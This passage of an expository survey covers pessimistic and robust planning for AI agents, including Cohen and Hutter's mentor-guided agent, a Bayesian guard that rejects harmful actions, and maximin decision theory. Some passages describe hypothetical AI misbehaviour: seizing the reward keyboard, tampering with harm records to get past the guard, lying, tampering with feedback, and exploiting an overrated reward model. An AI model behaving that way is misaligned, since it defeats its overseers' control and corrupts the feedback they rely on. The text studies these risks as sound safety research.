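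The researchers tested LUCID on a real robot arm serving a fried egg, and varied the friction by leaving the spatula bare or covering it with one of two kinds of tape. LUCID cut the failure rate from 44% to 13%. They also tried it without a filter, where an existing controller proposed eight short action sequences and they chose the one with the best worst-case prediction. The success rate doubled from 35% to 70%, though with 20 trials per method this is a difference of seven successes.

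### Adding the opponent at run time

All these methods need extra training with the opponent. *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis, 2026) instead adds the opponent after the agent has finished training. A designer can therefore see where the agent will be used before deciding how cautious it should be.

At each step, the agent uses its world model to simulate possible actions. After every simulated step, the opponent moves the predicted state s′ by a small amount δ to lower its value V. It repeats the update

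δ ← δ − α ∇V(s′ + δ)/‖∇V(s′ + δ)‖,

where ∇V is the gradient of the value and α is the step size. If δ leaves a ball of fixed radius around the prediction, the algorithm shrinks it back to the edge. One to three updates were enough to reach a minimum, though it might be only a local one. The agent then picks the actions that do best in these pessimistic simulations.

Herremans and colleagues tested the method on two simulated robots, a jointed arm called Reacher and a one-legged robot called Hopper. After training, they changed physical properties such as the weight of Hopper's body or the damping in Reacher's joints. The robust planner lost less performance than the original policy in all their tests. On Reacher, planning the same way without an opponent also helped considerably, but elsewhere the whole improvement often came from adding the opponent. Each decision took 0.01 to 0.15 seconds,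 depending on the task and the graphics card.

To guard against errors in the world model, the agent uses several copies of it, trained on different samples of the data, and stops a simulation when their predictions disagree too much. Without this cut-off, the robust planner did worse than the original policy on Reacher. On Hopper, the planner performed well with radius settings between 0.045 and 0.075 but worse at 0.12. Simulating too far ahead also hurt performance, because the model's errors accumulated beyond about 70 steps.

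The researchers tuned the radius by hand, raising it until normal performance collapsed and then tightening the cut-off. A radius chosen this way may work well, but there is no stated probability that the true environment falls within it.

The search can also miss the true worst case, because the opponent lowers the value that the agent learned for an undisturbed world. A robust value isn't available without retraining. Suppose a push decides whether the river robot must next cross by the ford or the bridge. At the best guesses, the ford is worth 9 and the bridge 5.94, so an opponent using these values sends the robot to the bridge. But the worst-case values are 5 for the ford and 5.7 for the bridge, so the ford is actually worse. Herremans and colleagues accept that their method has no formal guarantee. They expect the two values to agree in many control tasks, because a state such as an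 irrecoverable fall is bad under both.

### When the value is no longer a floor

For LUCID, Seo and Bajcsy prove that the robust safety value of any policy is at most its true safety value, as long as the true dynamics are in the set. But this theorem applies to the exact minimum, and their program computes an approximation. Let m(π) be the true minimum for policy π over the uncertainty set, and let m̂(π) be the value against the opponent that training or gradient search has found. If that opponent stays within the set, then

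m̂(π) = m(π) + g(π), with g(π) ≥ 0,

where g(π) is the amount by which the opponent falls short of the worst case. The true value of π is still at least m(π) if the set contains the true environment. It may be lower than m̂(π), however, and m̂(π) is the number that the planner reports.

The planner also makes the problem worse by choosing the policy with the highest m̂(π), which favours policies with a large g(π). This is the optimizer's curse again. Suppose the search finds the bridge's worst case, 5.7, but for the ford it stops at a risk of 0.3 instead of 0.5. The ford then appears to guarantee 7, so the robot chooses it, but the ford's actual worst case is 5, lower than the bridge's. This can happen even with a perfect uncertainty set, because the error is in the search.

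Errors in the search for a policy are less serious. If the planner finds a mediocre policy but computes its worst case exactly, the policy may earn less than the best one could, but its floor is valid. With an imperfect opponent, m̂(π) − η would still be a valid floor if someone could prove that g(π) never exceeds some number η. None of the methods above supplies such a number. The updates used by Chen and colleagues are guaranteed to converge only to a local solution, and Seo and Bajcsy say that their training may not reach the overall solution of the game. The value estimates also come from neural networks, which add their own errors.

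In the car experiment, LUCID classed 6.6% of the unsafe states as safe, which would never happen if the safety values were true lower bounds. The opponent's imperfect search is one possible cause, but the world model, the network that recognises failures and the calibrated limits could also have contributed.

Testing a policy against stronger attacks can disprove a claimed floor but can't establish one, because an untried attack might do more harm. Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) showed in *ARB4WM* how much the choice of attack matters by making small changes to the camera images of four agents with neural world models on 20 simulated tasks. On one group of tasks, the most robust agent averaged 0.82 out of 1 when the changes were random noise, and between 0.35 and 0.42 when they were optimised to cause harm.

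Zhang and colleagues compared five goals for the attack, such as lowering the agent's value estimates or making its choice of actions more random. No goal was the most harmful in more than 32 of the 80 combinations of agent and task, so a tester who used only one would have missed a more damaging attack in at least 60% of cases. A planner whose opponent searches in only one way could also miss more damaging attacks, and its reported value would not reveal the mistake.

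## A pessimistic agent that avoids unprecedented events

An imagined opponent can threaten an agent only with dangers that the agent's world models contain, and designers can't list every danger in advance. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, proved that a sufficiently pessimistic agent with unlimited computing power will probably never cause an event that has not happened before, even if its designers don't specify which events to avoid. The agent has a mentor, either a human or a policy known to be safe, who can act on its behalf.

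### Ranking world models by probability

Standard robust planning assumes that transition probabilities are roughly known in every state. Cohen and Hutter object that an agent can learn them only by exploring, which means experiencing the failures it is supposed to avoid. Their agent starts with a countable list of world models, each with a prior probability. The models need not be Markov, so their predictions can depend on everything that has happened so far.

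After each observation, the agent multiplies every model's probability by the probability which that model gave to the observation, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. To choose a policy, it ranks the models by these posterior probabilities and keeps the most probable ones until their total exceeds a fraction β. It then picks the policy π that maximises

min over ν in M_β of V(π, ν),

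where M_β is the set of models it kept and V(π, ν) is the policy's value in model ν. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and Cohen and Hutter multiply the discounted return by 1 − γ so that values do too.

Suppose the robot at the river has never used the ford or the bridge, or seen its mentor use them, and four world models fit its experience.

| World model | Posterior probability | Value of the ford | Value of the bridge |
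|---|---|---|---|
| The ford is safe | 0.70 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| The ford is risky | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Using the ford ends all reward | 0.04 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Using the bridge ends all reward | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0 |

The robot's choice depends on how far down the list it reads.

| β | Models kept | Ford's worst case | Bridge's worst case | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | Ford |
| 0.9 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | Bridge |
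| 0.97 | 3 | 0 | 0.6 | Bridge |
| 0.995 | 4 | 0 | 0 | Ask the mentor |

In the last row, every option could end in disaster according to some model, so the robot leaves the decision to its mentor. If the mentor takes the bridge and earns a reward, that refutes the fourth model. The robot then keeps three models and takes the bridge itself. It still avoids the ford, because nobody has used it yet.

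### When the agent asks for help

A pessimistic agent has little reason to try anything new, so it would learn very little on its own. The mentor supplies the missing experience. At every step, the agent decides whether to defer as follows:

1. It draws one world model at random, according to the posterior probabilities.
2. It draws a model of the mentor in the same way, from a separate list that it updates whenever the mentor acts.
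3. It calculates X, the value that this mentor would achieve in this world, and compares it with Y, the agent's own worst-case value.
4. It draws a positive random number Z, for example between 0 and 2, and defers if X is greater than Y + Z. It also defers whenever Y is 0.

With β = 0.9, the robot's worst-case value, Y, is 0.6. If it draws the world where the ford is safe and a mentor who wades across, X is 0.9, so it defers if Z is below 0.3, which has a probability of 15%. If it draws a mentor who takes the bridge, X is no higher than Y and the robot acts for itself.

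Cohen and Hutter assume that the real rewards never fall below some fixed positive number. A reward of 0 is then worse than any reward the agent will receive, and the agent's worst-case value is 0 only finitely many times.

### The theorem and a worked number

An event E can be any set of histories that end with an action, such as all those in which the robot has just stepped into a flooded river. Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability at least

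1 − (1 − β)/(c·w),

the agent never causes E for the first time at any point in its existence. Here w is the prior probability of the true world model. The number c compares that model with a twin, which is identical to it until E happens and gives a reward of 0 forever afterwards. If the twin's prior probability is a hundredth of w, then c is 0.01.

The theorem does not cover steps at which the mentor acts. If the mentor would never cause E either, E probably never happens.

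Suppose c = 0.01, w = 0.1, and the designers accept a 1% chance of failure. Then 1 − β can be at most 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.00001, so β must be at least 0.99999.

The proof shows where each factor comes from:

1. Until E happens, the twin and the true model give the same probability to everything the agent observes. Their posterior probabilities therefore rise and fall together, and the twin's stays at a hundredth of the true model's.
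2. Misleading observations can lower the true model's probability, but probably not by much. The chance that it ever falls to 1/k of its starting value is at most 1/k. With probability at least 99%, it therefore always stays above 0.001, and the twin's probability stays above 0.00001.
3. With β = 0.99999, the models that the agent leaves out have a total probability below 0.00001, so the twin is never among them.
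4. According to the twin, an action that causes E earns nothing from then on, so its worst-case value is 0. If another option has a positive worst-case value, the agent prefers it. Otherwise, the agent's own worst-case value is 0 and the mentor decides.

The bound in step 2 comes from a result about fair bets. The inverse of the true model's probability does not rise on average, so the probability that it ever multiplies by k is at most 1/k. If it were a share price and that probability were higher, people could expect to profit by buying the share and selling it once the price had multiplied by k.

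The agent's list contains every world model that a program can run within certain limits on time and memory. If the true world fits within those limits, and checking for E at every step takes little enough time and memory, then the twin is also on the list and nobody has to write it down. Whenever the true model's probability stays above 0.001, the agent keeps the twin for every such event with a c of at least 0.01.

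### How pessimistic the agent has to be

A designer can raise w by letting the mentor act alone at first, which gives the agent evidence for the true model. If this raised w from 0.1 to 0.9, the necessary β would fall to 0.99991. No amount of this evidence changes c, because the twin fits it as well as the true model does.

The value of c depends on how complicated the event is. More complicated events require a higher β, as michaelcohen (2020) notes in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, an AI Alignment Forum post about the work. Suppose a model's prior probability halves with every extra bit in its description. An event that takes 7 bits to specify then has a c of about 0.008, close to the value in the example. An event that takes 100 bits, roughly the information in a dozen typed characters, has a c of about 8 × 10^−31. With w = 0.1 and a 1% chance of failure, 1 −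 β could then be at most about 8 × 10^−34. The twin has to recognise the event from the agent's history, and for a catastrophe like the death of everyone on Earth, that could take far more than 100 bits.

Delayed harm also makes the event more complicated. The theorem concerns events that have happened once the agent has chosen its action, so lighting a long fuse does not count as an explosion. A designer can redefine the event as taking an action that will probably lead to an explosion. The agent would then avoid lighting the fuse, but only if the twin can recognise such actions within the limits on time and memory. This requires predicting an explosion, which may be much harder than noticing one.

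The agent at least has no reason to work towards an unprecedented event. Cohen and Hutter show that, with the same probability as in the theorem, a plan's worst-case value is 0 from the moment it causes E, so the event cannot serve as a step towards further reward.

### Catching up with the mentor

Cohen and Hutter prove that the probability that the agent asks its mentor for help approaches zero, so the agent does not avoid new events just by always asking. They also prove that, in the long run, its policy is worth at least as much as the mentor's. Both results hold with probability 1.

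The agent can't keep doing worse than the mentor without detecting it. As long as the mentor seems able to do better, the agent keeps deferring to it with some probability, and so keeps observing the results of the mentor's actions. The models in the agent's set then converge to correct predictions for those actions. Once even the most pessimistic model correctly predicts how well the mentor's policy does, the agent can choose that policy itself.

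Neither result gives a time by which it will hold. Cohen and Hutter point out that total loss can't be bounded in general in environments with traps, which an agent can enter but never leave. The requests may also never stop, even though their probability approaches zero.

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) gives a bound for a related agent, a pessimistic imitator that copies a human and asks for help when unsure. The sum over all time steps of the cubed probability of asking is finite. This still allows many requests. For example, a probability of 1/√t at step t would satisfy the bound, but the imitator would ask about 2,000 times in the first million steps and about 20,000 times in the first hundred million.

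An example from Cohen and Hutter shows that their agent can also outperform its mentor. At each step, the agent plays heads for a reward of 1 or tails for a reward of 1/2. The mentor tosses a fair coin, which earns 0.75 on average. For any value of β, the agent plays heads more than half the time in the long run.

The proof relies on discounting. If γ is 0.9, an agent that has just chosen tails and then alternates heads and tails has a value of 0.737, because the smaller reward comes first. To keep matching the mentor's 0.75, it has to play heads more often.

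Cohen and Hutter wondered whether a very pessimistic agent would become indistinguishable from its mentor. The example rules this out, since an observer can eventually tell them apart by counting heads. They prove the weaker result that, if a world model can recognise the actions the mentor would never take, the probability that the agent never takes one of them approaches 1 as β approaches 1.

The example also shows how the mentor can complete something the agent has started. Let E be the event that an observer becomes 99% sure the coin is unfair. A mentor who made every choice would probably never cause E, but with the agent in charge it happens with probability 1. When β is high, this is consistent with the theorem only if the decisive heads usually comes from the mentor. This does no harm in the coin game, but in a more dangerous setting the agent could create a situation in which a normally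 harmless action by the mentor has terrible consequences.

### What the guarantee assumes

The safety theorem and the performance results apply only if the agent's list of world models includes the true world. Cohen and Hutter suggest a list of all computable world models, which is long enough to make this a mild assumption. A practical agent would have a much shorter list, which might omit the true world. Appel and Kosoy's incomplete models, part of a theory called infra-Bayesianism, address this problem, but they don't give the same protection against unprecedented events.

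The mentor must also be safe. Someone on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that the system is safe only if the mentor knows what is safe. Cohen answered that the mentor only needs to act safely, which is easier than saying what safety requires. A careful driver, for example, can avoid accidents without being able to define them. However, the mentor has to keep acting safely in whatever situations the agent creates. At high levels of pessimism, the mentor also makes most of the early decisions, so the system is at first only about as safe and as fast as the mentor.

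The computation is far beyond any real machine. Cohen and Hutter give an algorithm that works backwards through every possible future, up to a horizon beyond which discounting makes rewards negligible. With γ = 0.9 and a permitted error of 0.01, the horizon is 44 steps. With three actions, two possible observations and two possible rewards, each step has 12 possible combinations, which gives about 3 × 10^47 futures. The agent has to evaluate them under each model it keeps, and at β = 0.99999 it may keep a great many models.

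The algorithm is also more pessimistic than the definition, because it lets the opponent choose a world model again at every step instead of choosing one for the whole future. The safety argument still holds, because an action that causes E is still worth 0. But the worst-case values can be too low, as they were in Grand-Clément's small process when the opponent could change its choice at every visit.

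The theorem applies to good events as well as bad ones. An agent that avoids the first flood also avoids the first cure for a disease, unless the mentor finds the cure first. Because c is larger for simple events, the agent gives up simple, harmless novelties before it becomes safe from complicated disasters. If the robot is pessimistic enough to avoid a disaster that takes 100 bits to describe, it will also refuse to use any new bridge that takes 20 bits to describe until its mentor has crossed it.

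### Can an agent be safe and useful without knowing what matters?

Rohin Shah, who summarised the work for the Alignment Newsletter in a comment on michaelcohen's post, thought people underrate the basic idea. Shah argued that not doing drastic things in new situations may be enough for AI systems to avoid the worst risks, and that risk aversion is one way to achieve this. But Shah doubted that a method that ignores human values could both rule out every catastrophe and be useful enough to replace other kinds of AI. Critics had raised the same doubt about impact measures, which penalise an agent for changing its surroundings too much.

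Cohen concedes much of this in the post, writing that it is unclear how useful the agent would be at a level of pessimism where people could be confident of its safety. The agent might never become much better than a human, and the safety results might not hold for practical approximations.

Cohen's writings contain several answers, though none is a direct reply to Shah. One is that avoiding some important dangers may require much less pessimism than the theorem suggests. Suppose an agent gets its rewards from an operator who types them on a keyboard, and two world models fit its experience equally well. In one, the reward depends on how satisfied the operator is, and in the other it depends on which keys are pressed. An ordinary agent that took the second model seriously might try to seize the keyboard. A pessimistic agent that keeps both models would assign that plan a low worst-case value,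 because in the first model seizing the keyboard would anger the operator.

Both models are fairly natural explanations of the data, so a moderate β might be enough to keep them both. This avoids needing a separate twin for each possible disaster. Cohen and Hutter present the argument as informal and say that readers should demand more rigour from reassuring arguments than from worrying ones.

Another answer is that a 99% pessimistic agent can still be useful, because it can exploit any pattern that is more than 99% likely to be real, and Cohen and Hutter expect that humans very often overlook such patterns. This is plausible, but an agent with β = 0.99 may ignore a thousand times as much probability as the agent in the worked example, where β = 0.99999. The arguments for usefulness and safety therefore describe rather different agents. Shah's doubt still applies to any disaster that only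 the theorem's twin would prevent.

### An adversary that learns from data

The 2020 post suggested a practical version, in which an adversary searches for a simple world model that fits past observations but makes the agent's plan look bad. Cohen's later essay *safety cases for pessimism* develops this idea for neural networks. The agent collects data by acting in the world. The adversary trains a world model on these data to make the agent's predicted rewards as low as possible, while keeping the model's prediction error, or loss, not much higher than that of the best model. The agent then trains inside this world model. Allowing the adversary more extra loss makes the agent more pessimistic.

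The allowance for extra loss plays the same role as β. Suppose the loss is the negative natural logarithm of a model's posterior probability, which penalizes both poor fit and complexity. In the worked example, the twin's probability stays above 0.00001 with probability 99%, so its loss exceeds that of the best model by at most ln 100,000, or about 11.5. That limit applies to the whole dataset. If a designer instead allowed an average extra loss of 0.001 per step, the total allowance over a million steps would be 1,000, enough for the adversary to contradict many observations outright.

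The essay uses this design for a safety case, a structured argument that a system won't behave in a particular dangerous way. The case against lying has four steps:

1. The designers supply training data in which every lie earns the lowest possible reward.
2. A world model in which all lies earn the lowest reward therefore fits the data well enough to be open to the adversary.
3. Training pushes the adversary towards low rewards, so it finds this model or one that punishes lies just as harshly.
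4. The agent trains in the adversary's world, where it can try lies that no human has ever encountered. They are punished there too, so it learns not to lie.

The conclusion should hold even if the most likely explanation of the data is that only lies people recognise get punished. Cohen makes the same argument about tampering with feedback. In the data, tampering would always earn the lowest reward. The most likely model might predict that successful tampering escapes punishment, but the adversary can choose a model in which it doesn't.

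The essay argues for all four steps but reports no experiments. Supplying the data may be harder than it looks, because people can punish only the lies they notice. If some lies in the data went unnoticed and earned high rewards, a model that assigns low rewards to all lies would predict those rewards badly and might exceed the loss limit. The third step depends on the adversary's search, which can miss the worst model, as can happen in other neural systems. The fourth step requires honest answers to keep a higher worst-case value than lies. The adversary's objective also favors models that assign low rewards to new kinds of honest answers, and only the data rule those models out.

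Two similar systems, RAMBO and the method of Chen and colleagues, use the same kind of adversary, and both have produced working policies for simulated robots. These experiments show that people can train such an adversary, but they didn't involve lies or tampering.

*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) applies pessimism to language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model learns to predict which responses people prefer, and the language model then learns to produce responses that score highly. The language model can learn to produce poor responses that the reward model overrates. The pessimistic method first trains the reward model on human preferences, then trains it to give low rewards to a policy that selects among several sampled responses. The language model then trains using this reward model. The opponent changes only the scores,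 so it can't represent a chain of events in which tampering succeeds and nobody finds out.

Cohen also applies pessimism to the problem of extracting information that an AI system has but people can't observe. Suppose a system guards a diamond and predicts what its cameras will show, and people want a second program, the reporter, to use the system's information to report whether the diamond is still there. They can train the reporter on videos that humans have labelled, but it might learn to report what a human would conclude from the video instead. That conclusion would be wrong if a thief fooled the cameras. Cohen suggests training many reporters that all fit the labels and raising the alarm if any of them reports a theft. This catches the theft if at least one reporter accurately reports the system's information, but it causes a false alarm whenever any reporter wrongly reports a theft.

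Cohen admits that an agent can't act if the adversary finds a plausible disaster for every action. It would help to give the agent more data showing that ordinary actions are harmless, give it a mentor, make the strange models more complicated so that they fall outside the loss limit, or make the agent pessimistic only about selected questions. If all of this fails, Cohen writes, an agent that does too little is a graceful failure and not a catastrophe. This is a fair point about a single agent whose owners can do without it, but it is less reassuring if the agent controls something that has to keep running, or if its owners respond by making it less pessimistic.

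### A guard that checks each action

A worst-case rule can also be used to supervise an agent that plans in some other way. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guard that estimates the probability of harm from each proposed action and rejects the action if the estimate exceeds a threshold. The paper compares the guard to a committee whose members hold different theories of the world, one of which is right, though nobody knows which. If the committee averages its members' estimates, it may outvote the member who correctly predicts harm, so the guard is safer using the highest estimate, which is never below the true probability.

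To exclude very implausible theories, the guard ranks theories by posterior probability and keeps each one whose probability is at least a fraction α of the running total up to and including it. With the four probabilities from the river example and α = 0.02, the guard keeps the first three theories and drops the fourth, because its probability of 0.01 is less than 0.02 times the running total of 1.

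Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is below δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the highest estimate among the kept theories is at least the true probability of harm at every step and for every action. The data do not have to be independent samples. If the true theory has a prior probability of 0.1 and δ = 0.01, α has to be below 0.001.

This is a hundred times less strict than the 0.00001 in the worked example, because the guard doesn't need a twin for each disaster. But each theory has to include an estimate of harm, so someone must provide a definition of harm or data about it. The true theory must still be on the list.

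They also prove a bound that doesn't require selecting a set of theories. It multiplies each theory's posterior probability by its estimate of harm, takes the highest result and divides it by δ times the true theory's prior probability. With the same numbers, the divisor is 0.001. A theory with a probability of 1% that predicts harm half the time would then give a bound of 5, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1. A simpler result holds for independent data. After enough observations, the theory with the highest product of probability and predicted harm never underestimates the danger, but the theorem doesn't give the number of observations needed.

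An agent might try to get around the guard by tampering with the records of harm. As long as the records are accurate, no amount of data can distinguish a theory about the harm that occurs from a theory about the harm that gets recorded. With a small enough α, the guard probably keeps both theories until the records are first wrong. It can therefore block the first attempt at tampering if the theory about real harm counts tampering as harmful. After a successful attempt, the false records would count as evidence against that theory, even though it is correct.

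Bengio and colleagues tested the guard on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Each arm's average reward depended on ten hidden binary numbers, so there were 1,024 theories, all equally probable at the start. The machine exploded and ended the game if a single reward exceeded a limit, so the arms with the highest average rewards were also the most dangerous. A game lasted at most 25 steps, and they ran 10,000 games for each setting.

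With α close to 0, the guard rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions but little reward. With α close to 1, it rejected few actions and the machine often exploded. At values in between, it performed much like a guard that averaged over all the theories, sometimes doing worse on both explosions and reward and sometimes better on both. The averaging guard avoided explosions completely when its threshold was low enough. For 99% confidence in this game, the theorem requires α to be just below 0.00001, which is low enough to make the guard overcautious.

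The test favoured averaging because the researchers drew the hidden numbers from the same distribution that the guard used as its prior. A worst-case rule is more useful when the prior is wrong. But the experiment gives no evidence that the worst-case guard achieves a better balance of safety and reward.

Even with a guard that knew the true theory, the machine exploded in many games when the guard allowed any action with up to a 10% chance of an explosion. If every action carried exactly that risk, 93% of games would end in an explosion within 25 steps. The risk limit for each action therefore has to be much lower than the risk people will accept over a whole task.

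Bengio and colleagues list overcaution as an open problem, because some simple theories may predict harm from harmless actions however much data the guard has. They suggest using a mentor to demonstrate safe behaviour, as in the 2020 design. A practical guard would also have to estimate the probabilities with a neural network, and the agent it supervises might learn to find actions whose danger the network underestimates.

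A later paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), also uses a guard, this time on an AI that makes predictions. People describe the harmful event in ordinary language, and the system keeps several interpretations of the description, each with its own probability. The guard withholds a prediction if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by at least a set amount, compared with staying silent. (The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)).) Because the comparison is with silence, a danger that exists anyway doesn't block every prediction. With a limit of 1, the guard would release a prediction that raises the risk from 10% to 11% (an increase of 0.11 in log-odds) but withhold one that raises it from 0.1% to 1% (an increase of 2.3).

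## Whether it is rational to assume the worst

The designs so far take it for granted that an agent should plan for the worst when it can't say how likely the worst is. The usual argument for this has three premises:

- Some uncertainty doesn't justify any single probability. Economists call it Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight.
- An agent facing such uncertainty should use the whole set of probabilities that its evidence leaves open.
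- It should value each option by its lowest expected reward over that set.

Together they give the maximin rule. Each is open to dispute, and many people who accept sets of probabilities reject the minimum.

### Evidence that doesn't settle on a number

Suppose an agent has seen one coin land heads in about half of 100 tosses. It has never seen a second coin tossed, and that coin may have any bias. If the agent has to give a single probability of heads, it will probably say 0.5 for both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) presents James Joyce's argument that these two beliefs differ in a way worth representing. Sets of probabilities can represent the difference, with a set containing only 0.5 for the first coin and a set running from 0 to 1 for the second.

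People often get a single probability by treating all possibilities as equally likely, but the result depends on how they describe the possibilities. Suppose a robot knows only that it will wade a 6-metre ford at between 1 and 3 metres per second, and so will take between 2 and 6 seconds. If all speeds are equally likely, it has a 1/2 chance of going slower than 2 metres per second. If all times are equally likely, the chance is 3/4. The Encyclopedia credits Chandler with using this difficulty to argue for sets of probability distributions, since the set of all distributions is the same under both descriptions.

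Defenders of single probabilities reply that the two coins differ because one more toss would hardly change the agent's estimate for the familiar coin but could change its estimate for the other a lot. This is true, but it doesn't explain why someone might reasonably prefer to bet on the familiar coin. Schoenfield argues that evidence always supports a precise probability, and that real agents may fall short of it only because their computing power is limited. Even on that view, a robot with limited computing power may need a set of probabilities.

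Accepting sets of probabilities can have uncomfortable consequences. *Should you go with your best guess?* points out that if our estimates of our long-term effects ought to be severely imprecise, we might be clueless about how our decisions affect the distant future.

### Ellsberg's urn

Daniel Ellsberg described the best-known case for using the whole set in 1961. An urn contains 30 red marbles and 60 others that are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one marble, and a winning bet pays 1.

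| The bet wins if the marble is | Probability of winning | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Blue | 0 to 2/3 | 0 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 to 1 | 1/3 |
| Blue or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single set of odds supports both preferences, because preferring red implies that red is more likely than blue, and adding yellow to both bets can't reverse that. The maximin rule produces both of these choices.

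It also lets an agent decline both sides of a bet. If the bet on blue costs 0.4, buying it could mean an expected loss of 0.4, and selling it could mean one of 0.27. A maximin agent therefore does neither, whereas an agent with a single probability always finds at least one side acceptable.

Ellsberg's choices are common but not universal, and some experiments suggest they are rarer than people used to think. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Al-Najjar and Weinstein think the choices come from an everyday rule of thumb that anyone who offers a bet probably has an advantage. If so, the choices are evidence of sensible caution towards other people, and give little support to caution towards a natural environment such as a river.

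### From the set to its minimum

An agent could use the whole set without ranking options by their worst case. It could instead rank them by their best case, by a weighted mixture of best and worst (Hurwicz's rule), or by how much it might regret them. Several authors have tried to use axioms to choose between such rules.

Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, studied an agent that knows what each action pays in each state of the world but has no idea how likely the states are. In the version published in 1954, Milnor proved that maximin is the only complete ranking of actions that meets six conditions:

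- Symmetry: relabelling the actions or states makes no difference.
- Strong domination: an action that pays more in every state ranks higher.
- Continuity: the ranking doesn't suddenly reverse as payoffs approach a limit.
- Row adjunction: adding a new action doesn't change the ranking of the old ones.
- Column duplication: listing the same state twice makes no difference.
- Convexity: if two actions are equally good, tossing a coin between them is at least as good as either.

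Column duplication, the requirement that splitting a state into two with identical payoffs should not change the choice, rules out averaging equally over the states. Suppose a ford pays 10 if the river is calm and 0 if it floods, while a bridge always pays 6. The ford averages 5, so an averaging agent takes the bridge. If the agent splits "calm" into "calm and sunny" and "calm and cloudy", the ford averages 6.67 and the agent switches to the ford. A maximin agent takes the bridge in both cases because the ford's worst payoff is still 0.

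But maximin violates another condition that Milnor considered, that adding the same amount to every action's payoff in one state shouldn't change the ranking of the actions. Suppose a sponsor gives the robot 10 whenever the river floods, whichever way it crosses. The ford's payoff is then 10 in both states, and the bridge's is 6 without a flood and 16 with one. The maximin agent switches from the bridge to the ford, although its choice doesn't affect what the sponsor gives. Anyone who accepts this condition along with symmetry, strong domination and row adjunction has to rank actions by their average payoff across the states.

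With infinitely many states, the maximin rule can allow even a strongly dominated choice. *Characterizing cautious choice* (Mosquera, Borm and colleagues, 2008) gives an example in which the agent and Nature each name a whole number. The agent's payoff rises with its number minus Nature's, but stays between two limits. Naming 2 gives a higher payoff than naming 1 whatever Nature does, but the maximin rule allows either because every number has the same worst case.

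Milnor's agent knows nothing about the states, so its opponent can pick any outcome. The robot at the river knows more, because it has ranges for the risks. In 1989, Gilboa and Schmeidler, in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, gave axioms that suit this case. They assumed that the agent's preferences are complete, transitive and continuous, and that it prefers acts with better outcomes in every state. They added two further conditions:

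- Certainty-independence: the agent prefers f to g exactly when it prefers a mixture of f and h to the same mixture of g and h, for any h that has the same outcome in every state.
- Uncertainty aversion: if the agent is indifferent between f and g, it finds a mixture of them at least as good as either.

An agent that meets all these conditions ranks every act f by

min over P in C of E_P[u(f)],

where u is a utility function and C is a closed, convex set of probability distributions. If the agent isn't indifferent between everything, its preferences determine C uniquely.

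Ellsberg's urn shows why h has to be constant. A bet on red guarantees 1/3 and a bet on blue guarantees 0, so a minimax agent prefers red. If a coin toss may replace either bet with a bet on yellow, the agent's preference reverses. The mixture of red and yellow guarantees only 1/6, while the mixture of blue and yellow guarantees 1/3, because the more yellow marbles there are, the fewer are blue. Mixing in a constant outcome can't cause this reversal because it can't cancel out the uncertainty in either bet.

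The agent ranks acts by their minimum because it is averse to uncertainty. An agent with the opposite attitude, which disliked such mixtures, would rank acts by their maximum. The theorem therefore gives someone who isn't already cautious little reason to become so. It also doesn't specify which probabilities should be in C, since that set comes from the agent's preferences. An agent can satisfy every axiom with a set that doesn't contain the truth, and its actual expected utility can then fall below the minimum it calculated.

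### Harsanyi's objection

In 1975 the economist John Harsanyi argued that maximin leads to absurd choices in ordinary life. Suppose someone in New York can take a tedious job there or a much better one in Chicago, but would have to fly to Chicago, and the plane might crash. A person who follows maximin has to stay in New York, however unlikely the crash, and for the same reason should never cross a street.

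The main reply is that this objection applies only to outcome-level maximin. Suppose the Chicago job is worth 10, the New York job 4 and death 0. If the evidence shows that the risk of a crash is at most 1 in 100,000, the expected value of choosing Chicago is at least 9.9999, so an agent that applies maximin to expected values over this range of risks takes the flight.

The reply is weaker when the disaster is much worse. Suppose death is worth −1,000,000 and the best guess for the risk is 1 in 10 million. Flying then has an expected value of about 9.9. But if a maximin agent can't rule out a risk of 1 in 100,000, it stays in New York, because at that risk the expected value of flying is slightly below 0. Its decision depends on the highest probability it can't rule out, which may be a hundred times its best guess.

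Harsanyi was criticising the philosopher John Rawls, who used maximin to choose principles of justice. Rawls recommended it only under special conditions: the chooser has no reliable probabilities, cares little for gains above the guaranteed minimum, and would find the worst outcomes of the other options intolerable. The job decision doesn't meet all these conditions. But this defence limits maximin to situations that do, and an agent that follows it needs some other way to recognise them.

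### When new information upsets a plan

Maximin agents can also disagree with their own earlier plans. Suppose someone draws a marble from Ellsberg's urn and will tell the agent whether it is yellow. If the marble is yellow, the agent wins 1. If it isn't, the agent may bet on red or blue, and wins 1 if the bet is correct.

Before hearing the news, the agent compares two plans. If it bets on blue, it wins on blue or yellow, which guarantees a 2/3 chance of winning. If it bets on red, it wins on red or yellow, which guarantees only a 1/3 chance. So it plans to bet on blue.

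The marble turns out not to be yellow. The standard way to update a set of probabilities is to apply Bayes' rule to each one separately, which puts the probability of red between 1/3 and 1 and the probability of blue between 0 and 2/3. Betting on red guarantees at least a 1/3 chance of winning, while the chance for blue could be zero, so the agent abandons its plan and bets on red.

If the agent foresees this, it will want to avoid the news. It can guarantee 2/3 by committing to blue in advance, but if it listens and then chooses, it will end up with the plan that guarantees 1/3, so it would pay up to a third of the prize to avoid free information.

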